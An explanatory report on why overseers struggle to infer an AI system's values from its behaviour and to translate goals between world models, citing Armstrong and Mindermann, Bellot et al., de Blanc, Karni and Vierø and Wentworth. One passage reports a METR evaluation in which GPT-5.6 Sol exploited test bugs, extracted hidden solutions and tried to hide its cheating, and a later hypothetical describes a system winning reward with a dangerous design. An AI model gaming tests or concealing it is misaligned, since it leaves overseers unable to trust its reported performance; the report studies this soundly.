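Suppose the overseer knows that the household system is perfectly rational. The overseer can still get the system's values backwards, because the solution in the previous section used the actual shares, while the system acts on the shares it believes in.

The original system, which we can call the keeper, values storing at 10 and throwing away at 2, and its beliefs are accurate. A hypothetical second system, the discarder, values storing at 2 and throwing away at 10, and it has the shares the wrong way round.

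| House | Actual share of storing | Value of "tidied" to the keeper | Value of "tidied" to the discarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much cupboard space | 80% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 |
| Little cupboard space | 20% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 |

Both systems value "left" at 5, so both have the roomy house tidied and leave the cramped one alone. Lotteries can't distinguish them either, since in each house the two systems give "tidied" the same value. The third house, which was used to test the overseer's assumptions, also gives the same result for both, because half of all tidying there is storing and both systems value tidying there at 6.

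More houses don't help, because each one adds an equation but also a new unknown, the share that the system believes in. With n houses, the overseer has n equations for n + 2 unknowns (n believed shares and two values), so it is always two equations short.

The records still limit what the values can be. An average must lie between the values it averages, so one way of tidying must be worth at least 8.4 and another at most 3.6. If there are only two ways, the overseer can conclude that the system values them differently, by at least 4.8, but not which one it values more.

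Correcting the discarder's beliefs would reveal its preferences. Once it accepted the real shares, it would value tidying at 3.6 in the roomy house and 8.4 in the cramped one, and would reverse both choices. Letting it choose the method would also reveal them, because it would throw everything away.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a hand that Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards. That pair is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have the pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he does. These two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is rational in both cases. In practice, they note, we would watch what Alice does in a hand where she knows Bob's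 cards to tell which she wants. That works because it fixes her beliefs.

### What accurate beliefs in training leave open

The discarder is odd because each time it had a roomy house tidied, it would expect the things to be gone but usually find them in the cupboard. A system that learns from results would notice this. This suggests assuming that a trained system is right about the situations it trained in, and asking how far that assumption narrows down its preferences.

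In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind work out what an observer can predict about a system's behaviour after its environment changes. They call a system "grounded" in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows from each of its decisions there. They consider this a reasonable assumption for a system that learned by reinforcement in that environment. They also assume that the observer knows what the system maximises, a utility variable Y between 0 and 1 that appears in the data.

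The system's world model is represented as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends by a fixed rule on other variables and on hidden factors. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable, for example by setting that variable to a constant, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Two models can make identical predictions about the original environment but different predictions about the effects of an intervention.

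For two decisions d and d\*, the "preference gap" is the expected utility of d minus the expected utility of d\*, according to the system's own model of the changed environment. The observer doesn't know which model the system has and so must consider every model consistent with the data. If the gap is positive in all of them, the system will not choose d\*.

In their Theorem 1, the change fixes some variables Z at the values z, and the system observes c before it decides. Among the training cases that followed decision d, let m be the probability that the system observed c and Z equalled z, let y be the average utility when both held, and let r be the probability that Z had some other value. Let m\*, y\* and r\* be the same figures for decision d\*. An observer can rule out d\* if and only if some alternative d satisfies

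m · y / (m + r) > (m\* · y\* + r\*) / (m\* + r\*).

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility the system could assign to d in the changed environment, and the second is the highest it could assign to d\*. The data show how things turned out when Z happened to equal z, but not how the other cases, which have probability r after d and r\* after d\*, would have turned out if something had forced Z to equal z. The theorem therefore counts those cases as complete failures for d and complete successes for d\*. If the first fraction is still larger, the observer can be certain that d is better by the system's own utilities. If not, two world models fit the data equally well but disagree about whether d is better.

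In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, and a blood-pressure variable Z equals 1 for two of them. The system knows exactly how often each treatment works, and it maximises the number of patients who recover. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them.

| Treatment | Share of all patients who had Z = 1 and recovered | Possible recovery rate if Z is 1 for everyone | Rate in one model | Rate in another model |
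|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% to 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% to 100% | 80% | 40% |

Both models in the table fit the training data perfectly, but a system with one of them would choose B, and a system with the other would choose A. The guaranteed gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in favour of B and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in favour of A. The observer can safely rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other is guaranteed to be positive, so it can't rule out either one, even though it knows the system's utility variable.

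What the observer can conclude depends heavily on how common the new condition was in training. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment B worked for all and A worked for half. If these rates stayed the same but such patients made up more than two thirds of the training data, instead of two fifths, the guaranteed gap in favour of B would be positive, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

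Bellot and colleagues also show which kinds of further information help:

- If the system is grounded in several environments, and experimenters have already fixed some of the relevant variables in them, the observer can use the best bound that any of these environments provides.
- Knowledge of the causal structure also narrows the range. In the medical example, it helps to know that a measured third variable accounts for any hidden common cause of Z and recovery.
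- If nobody knows how the environment will change, only which variables the change will affect, the data put no limit on the gap. Data about the new population help if the system has them too. For older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, the guaranteed gaps are at least −0.55 and −1.

Weaker assumptions about the system widen the range again. If its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the guaranteed gaps in the original example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. A system that doesn't notice small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the observer can count on it to choose an option only if that option is better by some margin.

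One variation is very close to the subject of this report. In it, the medical system may have formed its own concept of health and be maximising that instead of the marker the doctors record. "Healthy" according to the marker is a category, and the system may value only some of the cases in it. If at least 90% of the patients with a healthy marker are also healthy by the system's concept, the guaranteed gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the marker relates to the system's concept, both gaps are −1, and the training data don't help predict the system's choice.

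### Known preferences can reveal beliefs

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem seems to count against this case. If an observer knows an agent's utility, and the agent does well under enough changes to its environment, the observer can work out the agent's causal model from its choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the method with an agent that picks one of two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent so, and raises α until the agent switches treatments. At the switching point, the two treatments must have the same expected utility. If the agent switches at α = 0.25, then 0.25 times the advantage it expects from one treatment when the variable is 1 equals 0.75 times the advantage it expects from the other when the variable is 0. So it expects the first advantage to be three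 times the second. Each switching point gives one such equation, and the proof combines many of them to recover the whole model.

The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the decision affects the agent's score directly but not the variables that feed into it. The experimenter can change the variables one at a time, or hide some of them from the agent, and the agent always knows which change is in force. If its policy is optimal after every such change, the observer recovers exactly which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences the score. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most δ, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Levine points out that the agent's good choices imply this model, and that the theorem doesn't establish whether anything inside the agent represents it.

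In a follow-up with David Abel, Richens and Everitt considered agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. An observer who again knows the goals needs only the agent's policy to estimate the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For goals with n steps in sequence, the error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The 2024 theorem is compatible with the limits on prediction because the two results assume different data. The medical observer had seen the system only in its training environment. The observer in the 2024 theorem has seen the agent respond to every change on a long list, which would include setting Z to 1 for everyone. So an overseer can use the theorem to learn what a system believes, but only after watching the system in situations very like the ones they want to predict.

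In the tidying example, the value of tidying is qa + (1 − q)b, where a and b are the system's values for storing and throwing away, and q is the share of tidying it believes is storing. If the overseer knows that a is 10 and b is 2, a measured value of 8.4 means that q is 0.8, so one house is enough to find the system's belief about that house. If the overseer knows q instead, two houses are enough to find a and b. Knowing either the beliefs or the preferences therefore lets the overseer infer the other from the choices. When neither is known, the discarder fits the choices as well as the keeper does. Levine states that, without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone.

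### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

An overseer will usually have a good but slightly wrong guess about a system's beliefs and rationality. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in this guess can lead to a large error in the inferred values. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low number means that an agent can act on one and lose little by the standard of the other. If the transition probabilities the observer assumes differ at all from those the agent plans with, the error in the inferred rewards can reach 0.5, which means that the inferred and true rewards are close to unrelated. This holds for all three standard behavioural models, which assume that the agent is optimal or that it randomises in one of two common ways. It also holds for an error in the discount factor, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily.

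In the tidying example, a system might value storing at 1,010 and throwing away at −3,998. If it believes that 80% of tidying is storing, it values tidying at 0.8 × 1,010 − 0.2 × 3,998 = 8.4, the same value the keeper gives it, because the large additions cancel. If it believes the share is 79%, it values tidying at about −42. An overseer who wrongly assumed that the system believed 80% would then conclude that it detests tidying even in a house where 80% of tidying is storing, when it would choose to tidy there. Wrong assumptions about the discount factor have a similar effect. The shaping terms from the previous section cancel only at the right discount factor, so an overseer who assumes another one will mistake them for real rewards.

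If an agent randomises, a wrong guess about how much it randomises is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. But a method that assumes perfect optimality fails if the agent departs from optimality at all.

These results concern the worst case, and the values in the example are bizarre. Skalse and Abate add a similar caveat to another of their theorems, in which tiny changes in the observed policy lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Their proof shows this only for agents that are close to indifferent about everything, which they say are probably rare. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

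For ordinary values, the size of the overseer's error depends heavily on how different the situations are. Suppose the keeper believes that the shares of storing in the two houses are 75% and 25%, and the overseer solves the equations with 80% and 20%. The overseer gets about 9.3 for storing and 2.7 for throwing away, when the true values are 10 and 2. That is good enough for most purposes. But suppose the two houses differ very little, and the overseer takes the shares to be 52% and 48% when the keeper believes they are 48% and 52%. Although each share is off by only four points, the overseer now gets 2 for storing and 10 for throwing away, and wrongly concludes that the keeper prefers throwing away to storing.

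### What further assumptions can restore

People often agree about what someone wants, even though the planner-reward result applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation and that go beyond favouring simple explanations. They call these "normative assumptions", and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. One such assumption might be that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend stating these assumptions openly and looking for the smallest sufficient set. They expect there to be many possible sets between full rationality, which is false of people, and simplicity alone, which is too weak.

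*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* shows what this can look like in practice. The method starts from a class of possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, degree of randomness and way of discounting the future. It then uses Bayes' rule,

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ),

to work out how probable each agent θ is after the observed actions. In one test, an agent went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. A method that allowed only for random error inferred that it preferred donuts. The joint method allowed for temptation as well, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This probability went up when the researchers made very random behaviour less likely at the outset, so the result depends partly on what they assumed.

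The choice of class matters even more. Every agent in it is more likely to take an action the better it expects that action to turn out. This mild normative assumption excludes the negated pair before any data come in. The data also can't separate two agents in the class that would act identically. If an overseer starts out 95% confident that the household system is the keeper and 5% that it is the discarder, the tidying records won't change those figures.

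That may still be an acceptable position. The negative results show that a rival explanation exists, but not that it is likely. To accept it, an overseer who trained the discarder would have to explain how its false beliefs survived so much contrary experience. But the overseer's 95% confidence would then come entirely from knowledge of the training, not from the choices.

An overseer can also test a belief separately by offering a bet. When a roomy house is going to be tidied in any case, the overseer can let the system choose between a prize if the things turn out to be stored and the same prize with a stated probability. If the prize is worth the same to the system however the room is tidied, it will be indifferent when the stated probability equals the probability it gives to the things being stored, which is 80% for the keeper and 20% for the discarder. The discarder could pass for the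 keeper only if the prize were worth sixteen times as much to it when the things had been stored. The overseer can't rule this out completely from choices alone, but most people would be willing to assume that it is false. The overseer can offer such bets only on distinctions that they can name and observe, because both sides must understand the terms and the overseer must be able to check the outcome.

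## The case that a goal must be translated into the system's world model

A bet can test a system's beliefs only about outcomes the overseer can name. The same limit applies earlier, when the overseer sets the goal. Suppose the designers of the household system give it a utility function with two entries, 8 for "tidied" and 5 for "left". The system's world model contains "stored" and "thrown away", but the function has no entry for either. The system can't compare plans until it has the missing values, and if the designers don't supply them, training or the system's own reasoning will. Some researchers therefore see the mismatch as first a problem of specifying the goal, and only then a problem of inferring preferences.

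A June 2026 evaluation shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on whether cheating counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure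 reliable.

The category "passed the test" covers both doing the task as intended and getting around the scoring. METR already distinguishes the two and normally counts the second as a failure, but it can apply that rule only to the cheating it detects. The Decoder reports that the model also tried to hide its cheating, which suggests that it represented the difference too. A goal of "pass the tests" would value both outcomes equally. The scores also can't establish that the model prefers cheating, since cheating may have been the easier way to pass.

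### Making diamonds after a change in physics

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, examines a goal that looks much easier to define than "tidied". In its example, designers want a system with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

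Suppose the designers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the system's world model, every atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

Experiments then show that atoms have nuclei containing protons and neutrons. If the system switches to a model built from these particles, there are no type-6 objects left to count, and every future scores zero. The commonsense fix is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and keep counting. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem.

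A system that scores almost every future at zero may keep acting. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to atoms being indivisible, and that in this case plan A would produce 10 units of diamond and plan B would produce 5. If atoms have nuclei, both plans score zero. Plan A's expected score is therefore 0.01 and plan B's is 0.005, so the system chooses A regardless of what either plan would do to real diamonds.

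Arbital's version of the system can't consider nuclear worlds. The simplest atomic world that fits its observations contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the system's camera. The system would try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this computer, but Arbital does not predict what actions it would take.

Designers who used today's physics would avoid this failure, but they would still be relying on nobody ever finding anything beneath quarks and quantum fields. They would probably have problems well before then, because a practical system would not model an aeroplane atom by atom. It would model wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. If the system is learned, its designers may also not know where its model represents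 diamond, even if they know exactly what diamond is.

Redefining carbon also raises questions that didn't arise under the old goal. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The old definition doesn't determine whether diamond made from it counts, because its writers didn't know that carbon came in different kinds. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's abilities but not others. Learning more physics or biology won't answer either question. The system could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and its old definition of a programmer may also have referred to carbon atoms.

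### Carrying a utility function across with a map between states

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a procedure for carrying a goal from one model to another. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a utility function U on the states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and gives each new state the average value of the old states it maps to:

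U₁(j) = Σ φ(i | j) × U(i),

where j is a new state, φ(i | j) is the probability that the map sends j to the old state i, and the sum runs over the old states. Since the map is probabilistic, a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

To find the map, de Blanc treats each model as a machine with a finite number of states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. The search also needs a second map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.

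With a good pair of maps, either model can do the other's job. We could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ.

The two models should also predict the same observations:

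A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the observation terms that doesn't fit the matrix sizes, but the intended formula is clear from the text.) De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of maps is the one with the lowest total.

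De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the original four squares.

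| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates well, and the agent still goes to the right end. The other goal translates less clearly, because old square 3 was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the method favours the second from the right. If the agent had wanted to be third from the left, it would now go to the wrong place.

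Some of the method's steps are arbitrary. The total weights every state equally, including states the agent will never visit. It also ignores the utility function, so a mistake about the most valuable state counts no more than a mistake about a worthless one. De Blanc's program improved random starting maps step by step and got stuck at several different solutions. De Blanc reports the best one from ten runs, calls the method ad hoc, and says it would take too much computation for large models.

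Structure alone can also be insufficient to translate a goal. Suppose an agent wants a coin to lie heads up and can turn it over, but can't see either face. Because turning the coin affects both faces in the same way, a map from the agent's old model to its new one that swaps heads and tails scores exactly as well as one that doesn't. If the agent uses the swapped map when it changes models, it might turn over a coin that already lay heads up.

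The most important limitation for an overseer with coarse categories is in the formula for U₁. If the map sends both "stored" and "thrown away" to "tidied", both get the value 8. This produces one of the systems that earned full reward in the earlier training example, the one that values any tidied room at 8, even if everything in it was thrown away. More generally, any map that sends each fine state to the category that contains it makes the system indifferent between fine states in the same category.

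A goal translated into a finer world model may not match what people want, even when the finer model raises no new moral question. Suppose an agent wants to be as far as possible to the right on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and discovers that there are really a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. A map that drops the last digit gives positions 90 and 99 the same value, but most people would expect the agent to go to 99. To get that result, the designers have to add a preference, found in neither model, about how to extend preferences, such as favoring smooth utility functions over stepped ones.

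### What decision theory fixes when the possibilities grow

Economists have asked how a rational agent should change its mind when it discovers possibilities it had never considered. Bayes' rule covers only the opposite case, in which new information eliminates possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives rules for three kinds of discovery.

In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states. Adding a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because each of the original four states splits in two, one for each possible consequence of the new act.

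Karni and Vierø prove that, under their axioms, the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same when an agent discovers a new act or consequence. Suppose an agent gave two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and after discovering a new consequence it gives a total of 0.2 to the new states. The old states must then have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2. If a new act instead splits the state with probability 0.6 in two, the parts must add up to 0.6. The axioms don't determine how that 0.6 is divided, so the parts could be 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3 each. They also don't determine the total probability of the new states in the first example. Karni and Vierø don't see this as a special weakness, because ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with either.

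The third kind of discovery is a new link between known acts and known consequences. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but they gave no probability to a link between them. Once people understood the link, they could see that the bowls were a bad idea without making any new value judgments, because they already knew how bad yellow fever was.

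A new consequence is different because the agent has no value for it yet. One of Karni and Vierø's axioms requires the agent to keep ranking gambles on the old consequences as it did before. The old utilities therefore carry over, but the theorem requires only that the new consequence have some utility, not any particular one. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent assign utility to consequences it can't yet imagine. This gives the agent an attitude to surprises in general, which may not determine how it values a particular surprise.

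The ratio rule is open to question, since discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Someone who learns that a house has a hidden cellar might reasonably change their mind about whether the missing furniture is in the attic or the garage. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version in which a new consequence can rule out states that the agent used to think possible.

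These theorems add consequences and split states, whereas the tidying example splits a consequence. But we can apply the averaging formula to it. If "tidied" was worth 8 in a house where 80% of tidying is storing, and the old value was a correct average, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 8,

where a is the value of storing and b the value of throwing away. One house is again not enough to fix both values: 8 and 8 would fit, and so would 5 and 20. And the owners of the house might not accept even this one equation. On learning that "tidied" sometimes meant the loss of their family photographs, they might well say that 8 had been a mistake.

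### Why an optimiser needs the translation to be right almost everywhere

A wrong value for a rare fine state may seem unimportant. How much it matters depends on what the system does with the translation. A system that has learned people's values, in their own categories, could use them to plan in several ways:

- It could do what the people would do. It then needs no translation, but it also won't do much better than they would.
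- It could search for the plan that looks best according to the people's own world model. Such a system can find plans they would have missed, but it can't use anything it knows and they don't. If a plan depends on a technology that their model doesn't contain, their model will predict that the plan does nothing.
- It could translate their values into its own world model and search for the best plan there. This uses all of its knowledge, but the plans are only as good as the translation.

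With the third method, the search leads the system to states that the translation overvalues. The robot vacuum cleaner's world model has 10,240 fine states. Suppose the translation is right about all of them except one bad state, which it values above all the others. A system that picked states at random would end up there once in 10,240 tries on average, but a system that looks for the highest value will go there every time it can. Undervaluing one good state is less dangerous, because the system can usually find another that is nearly as good.

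Some things people care about are also harder to translate than diamond. For example, a person may want to stay in control of their own decisions. A translation of this wish would have to give a low value to every course of events in which the system manipulates the person, including by methods nobody has thought of. Autonomy also may not correspond to anything a system needs to predict the world, whereas diamond has a stable physical structure that helps predict how it behaves.

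Leaving something out of the goal can do as much harm as mistranslating it. Suppose a household system has ten hours a week for tidying and for looking after people's belongings. It spends two hours on each and is idle for the rest. People's satisfaction equals the hours of tidying multiplied by the hours of care, but the system's goal includes only tidying.

| Hours of tidying | Hours of care | People's satisfaction |
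|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the system uses its idle hours, and people are better off. An overseer who checked then would conclude that the goal was working. Once the idle hours run out, the system can do more tidying only by taking time from care, and satisfaction falls to zero. Five hours each of tidying and care would have given a satisfaction of 25.

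Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in 2020. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the system's objective includes only some of those attributes. They found the exact conditions under which optimising any such objective for long enough makes people's utility arbitrarily low. They also showed that people can do better by revising the objective along the way. The result depends on the attributes competing for resources. If the household system had separate hours for care that it couldn't spend on tidying, leaving care out of the goal would do no further damage.

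An objective that omits care puts all weeks with eight hours of tidying into one category, whatever happened to the belongings. The system in the example is indifferent to care and spends the time elsewhere. An overseer who watched it cut the hours of care could easily mistake this indifference for dislike.

### Values about things the other model may not contain

A goal also can't be translated if the system's world model contains nothing that corresponds to it, and Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this can happen. Most of the things people value are latent variables in their world models, meaning quantities that explain observations but that no one observes directly. For example, we infer from a smile that someone is happy, but we want the person to be happy, so a grimace that looks like a smile would not satisfy us.

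People's values can even depend on things they will never find out. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a good life. Behaviour gives little evidence about such values. If nothing a person does can affect a stranger's happiness, even perfectly rational choices won't show how much the person cares about it.

Asking people directly can also mislead the system. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows people pictures from different possible worlds, some with a genocide under way in a remote country, and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to the worlds where they notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, but they miss the other genocides. The system concludes that people want to keep genocides out of the news.

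Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some of the person's latent variables probably have no counterpart. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, a system with an accurate world model has nothing to assign the value to. The system could plan with the person's model, but that model makes poor predictions. If it plans with its own, the person's utility function may have no inputs. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* treats such incommensurable models as a separate problem from cases in which one coarse item has several finer versions.

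Other concepts seem to carry over from one world model to another. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree teaches an observer something about the rest. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise this pattern, because it helps with prediction. If most of what people value is like trees in this respect, translation could work well in practice, even without knowing what conditions would guarantee it.

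The same problem arises when an overseer tries to learn a system's preferences. Here the utility function belongs to the system, and its inputs are latent variables in the system's model. If the system cares about a quantity that has no counterpart in the overseer's model, the overseer could know every number in the utility function and still not know what the system wants. In the tidying example, the overseer solved for a and b using the labels "stored" and "thrown away". Without those labels, the overseer would have learned only that the system values one thing at 10 and another at 2.

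### Whether translation is the main difficulty

One commenter on Arbital's article thinks this whole line of research starts in the wrong place, because the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to build a model of the world by hand and write the goal into it, which nobody expects to work for real systems. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter accepts that it is hard to make a system care about things in the world and not just its own observations, but thinks the diamond problem is a strange way to describe that difficulty.

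A related objection is that translation doesn't help with inferring values. Even if people and the system used the same categories, the system would still have to tell people's values apart from their mistakes, and the ambiguity between planner and reward function would be just as bad. A method that could overcome this ambiguity would have to deal with people's false beliefs and muddled concepts, and would probably solve the translation problem too.

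Researchers who work on translation reply that even a simple version would be useful for systems that carry out concrete physical tasks, where the designers already know what they want and nobody has to infer it. They also say they see few promising ways to attack the inference problem directly. This is a fair reason to do the research, but by offering it they concede that translation alone would not give a system the right values.

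Another objection comes from language models. A system trained on human writing can learn how people use "diamond" and "tidied", including in awkward cases, so designers might be able to state a goal in ordinary words and leave the translation to the system. That possibility weakens the case for building maps by hand.

But a system can understand a goal without adopting it. Suppose training rewards a system whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The system may know exactly what the person means, including that they want the generator to be safe. It will still earn the reward with a dangerous design if the person won't notice the danger until after pressing the button. In the same way, the household system might be able to explain that people who ask for a tidy room want to keep their things, whatever its own values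 were.

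## Whether learned systems share human concepts

Translating a goal into a system's world model, or betting with the system about what it expects, would be much easier if the system already made the same distinctions as people. Wentworth's remark about aliens and trees suggests that it might, since anything that learns to predict the world should find the concepts that help with prediction. Informal evidence also supports this. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and can graft or merge separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, collect these observations and ask when one can prove that a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another.

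### When one model's concept must appear in another

In their set-up, two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain what they observe with latent variables. They give the same probabilities to every possible observation of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those observations with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

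Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Everything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁.

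They call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. We can measure the temperature from a small chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by looking at those in a distant chunk.

The theorem assumes that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice is then guaranteed that Bob's latent variable determines hers if and only if hers is natural. For the "if" part, suppose X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable. Her variable is then information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Bob's variable contains all such information because it satisfies mediation, so it determines hers. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function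 of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more. If Bob's variable satisfies the mediation condition to within ε₁ bits, and each part of the world leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin 2,000 times, and beforehand they think every bias (probability of heads) between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Let X₁ be the first thousand tosses and X₂ the second thousand. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds roughly, since either half usually gives the bias to within about 0.03. Bob may never have thought about the probability of heads, and may instead explain the tosses by where the coin's centre of mass lies. But if his explanation accounts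 for everything the two halves have in common, one can work out the approximate bias from it.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the uncertainty for a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which tells us whether heads or tails came up more often. After seeing one batch of a thousand tosses, an observer has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other batch. (A fair toss has 1 bit.) Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. The table compares this with other quantities that Alice might care about.

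| Quantity | Makes the halves independent? | Recoverable from either half? | Must Bob's model determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | To within about 0.03 | To about that precision |
| Whether most tosses in a half are heads | No | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| The result of the 17th toss | No | Only from the first half | No |
| The bias and the 17th toss together | Yes | Only the bias | Only the bias |

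### What the theorem does not guarantee

The concept in the third row of the table fails the redundancy condition. Only one part of the world records the 17th toss, so an agent can explain everything the halves have in common without representing it. Some things people value also fail the condition. One example, from Wentworth's earlier work on pointers, is the happiness of a friend who disappeared ten years ago, which may not have left traces in two separate places that anyone could compare.

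The guarantee also does not cover fine distinctions within a concept that does carry over. An agent can distinguish a bias of 0.6 from a bias of 0.8 using either half of the tosses, but neither half is enough to distinguish 0.600 from 0.601, which would take about a million tosses. Two agents could therefore agree on "a bias of about 0.6" but subdivide it differently, or only one of them might subdivide it.

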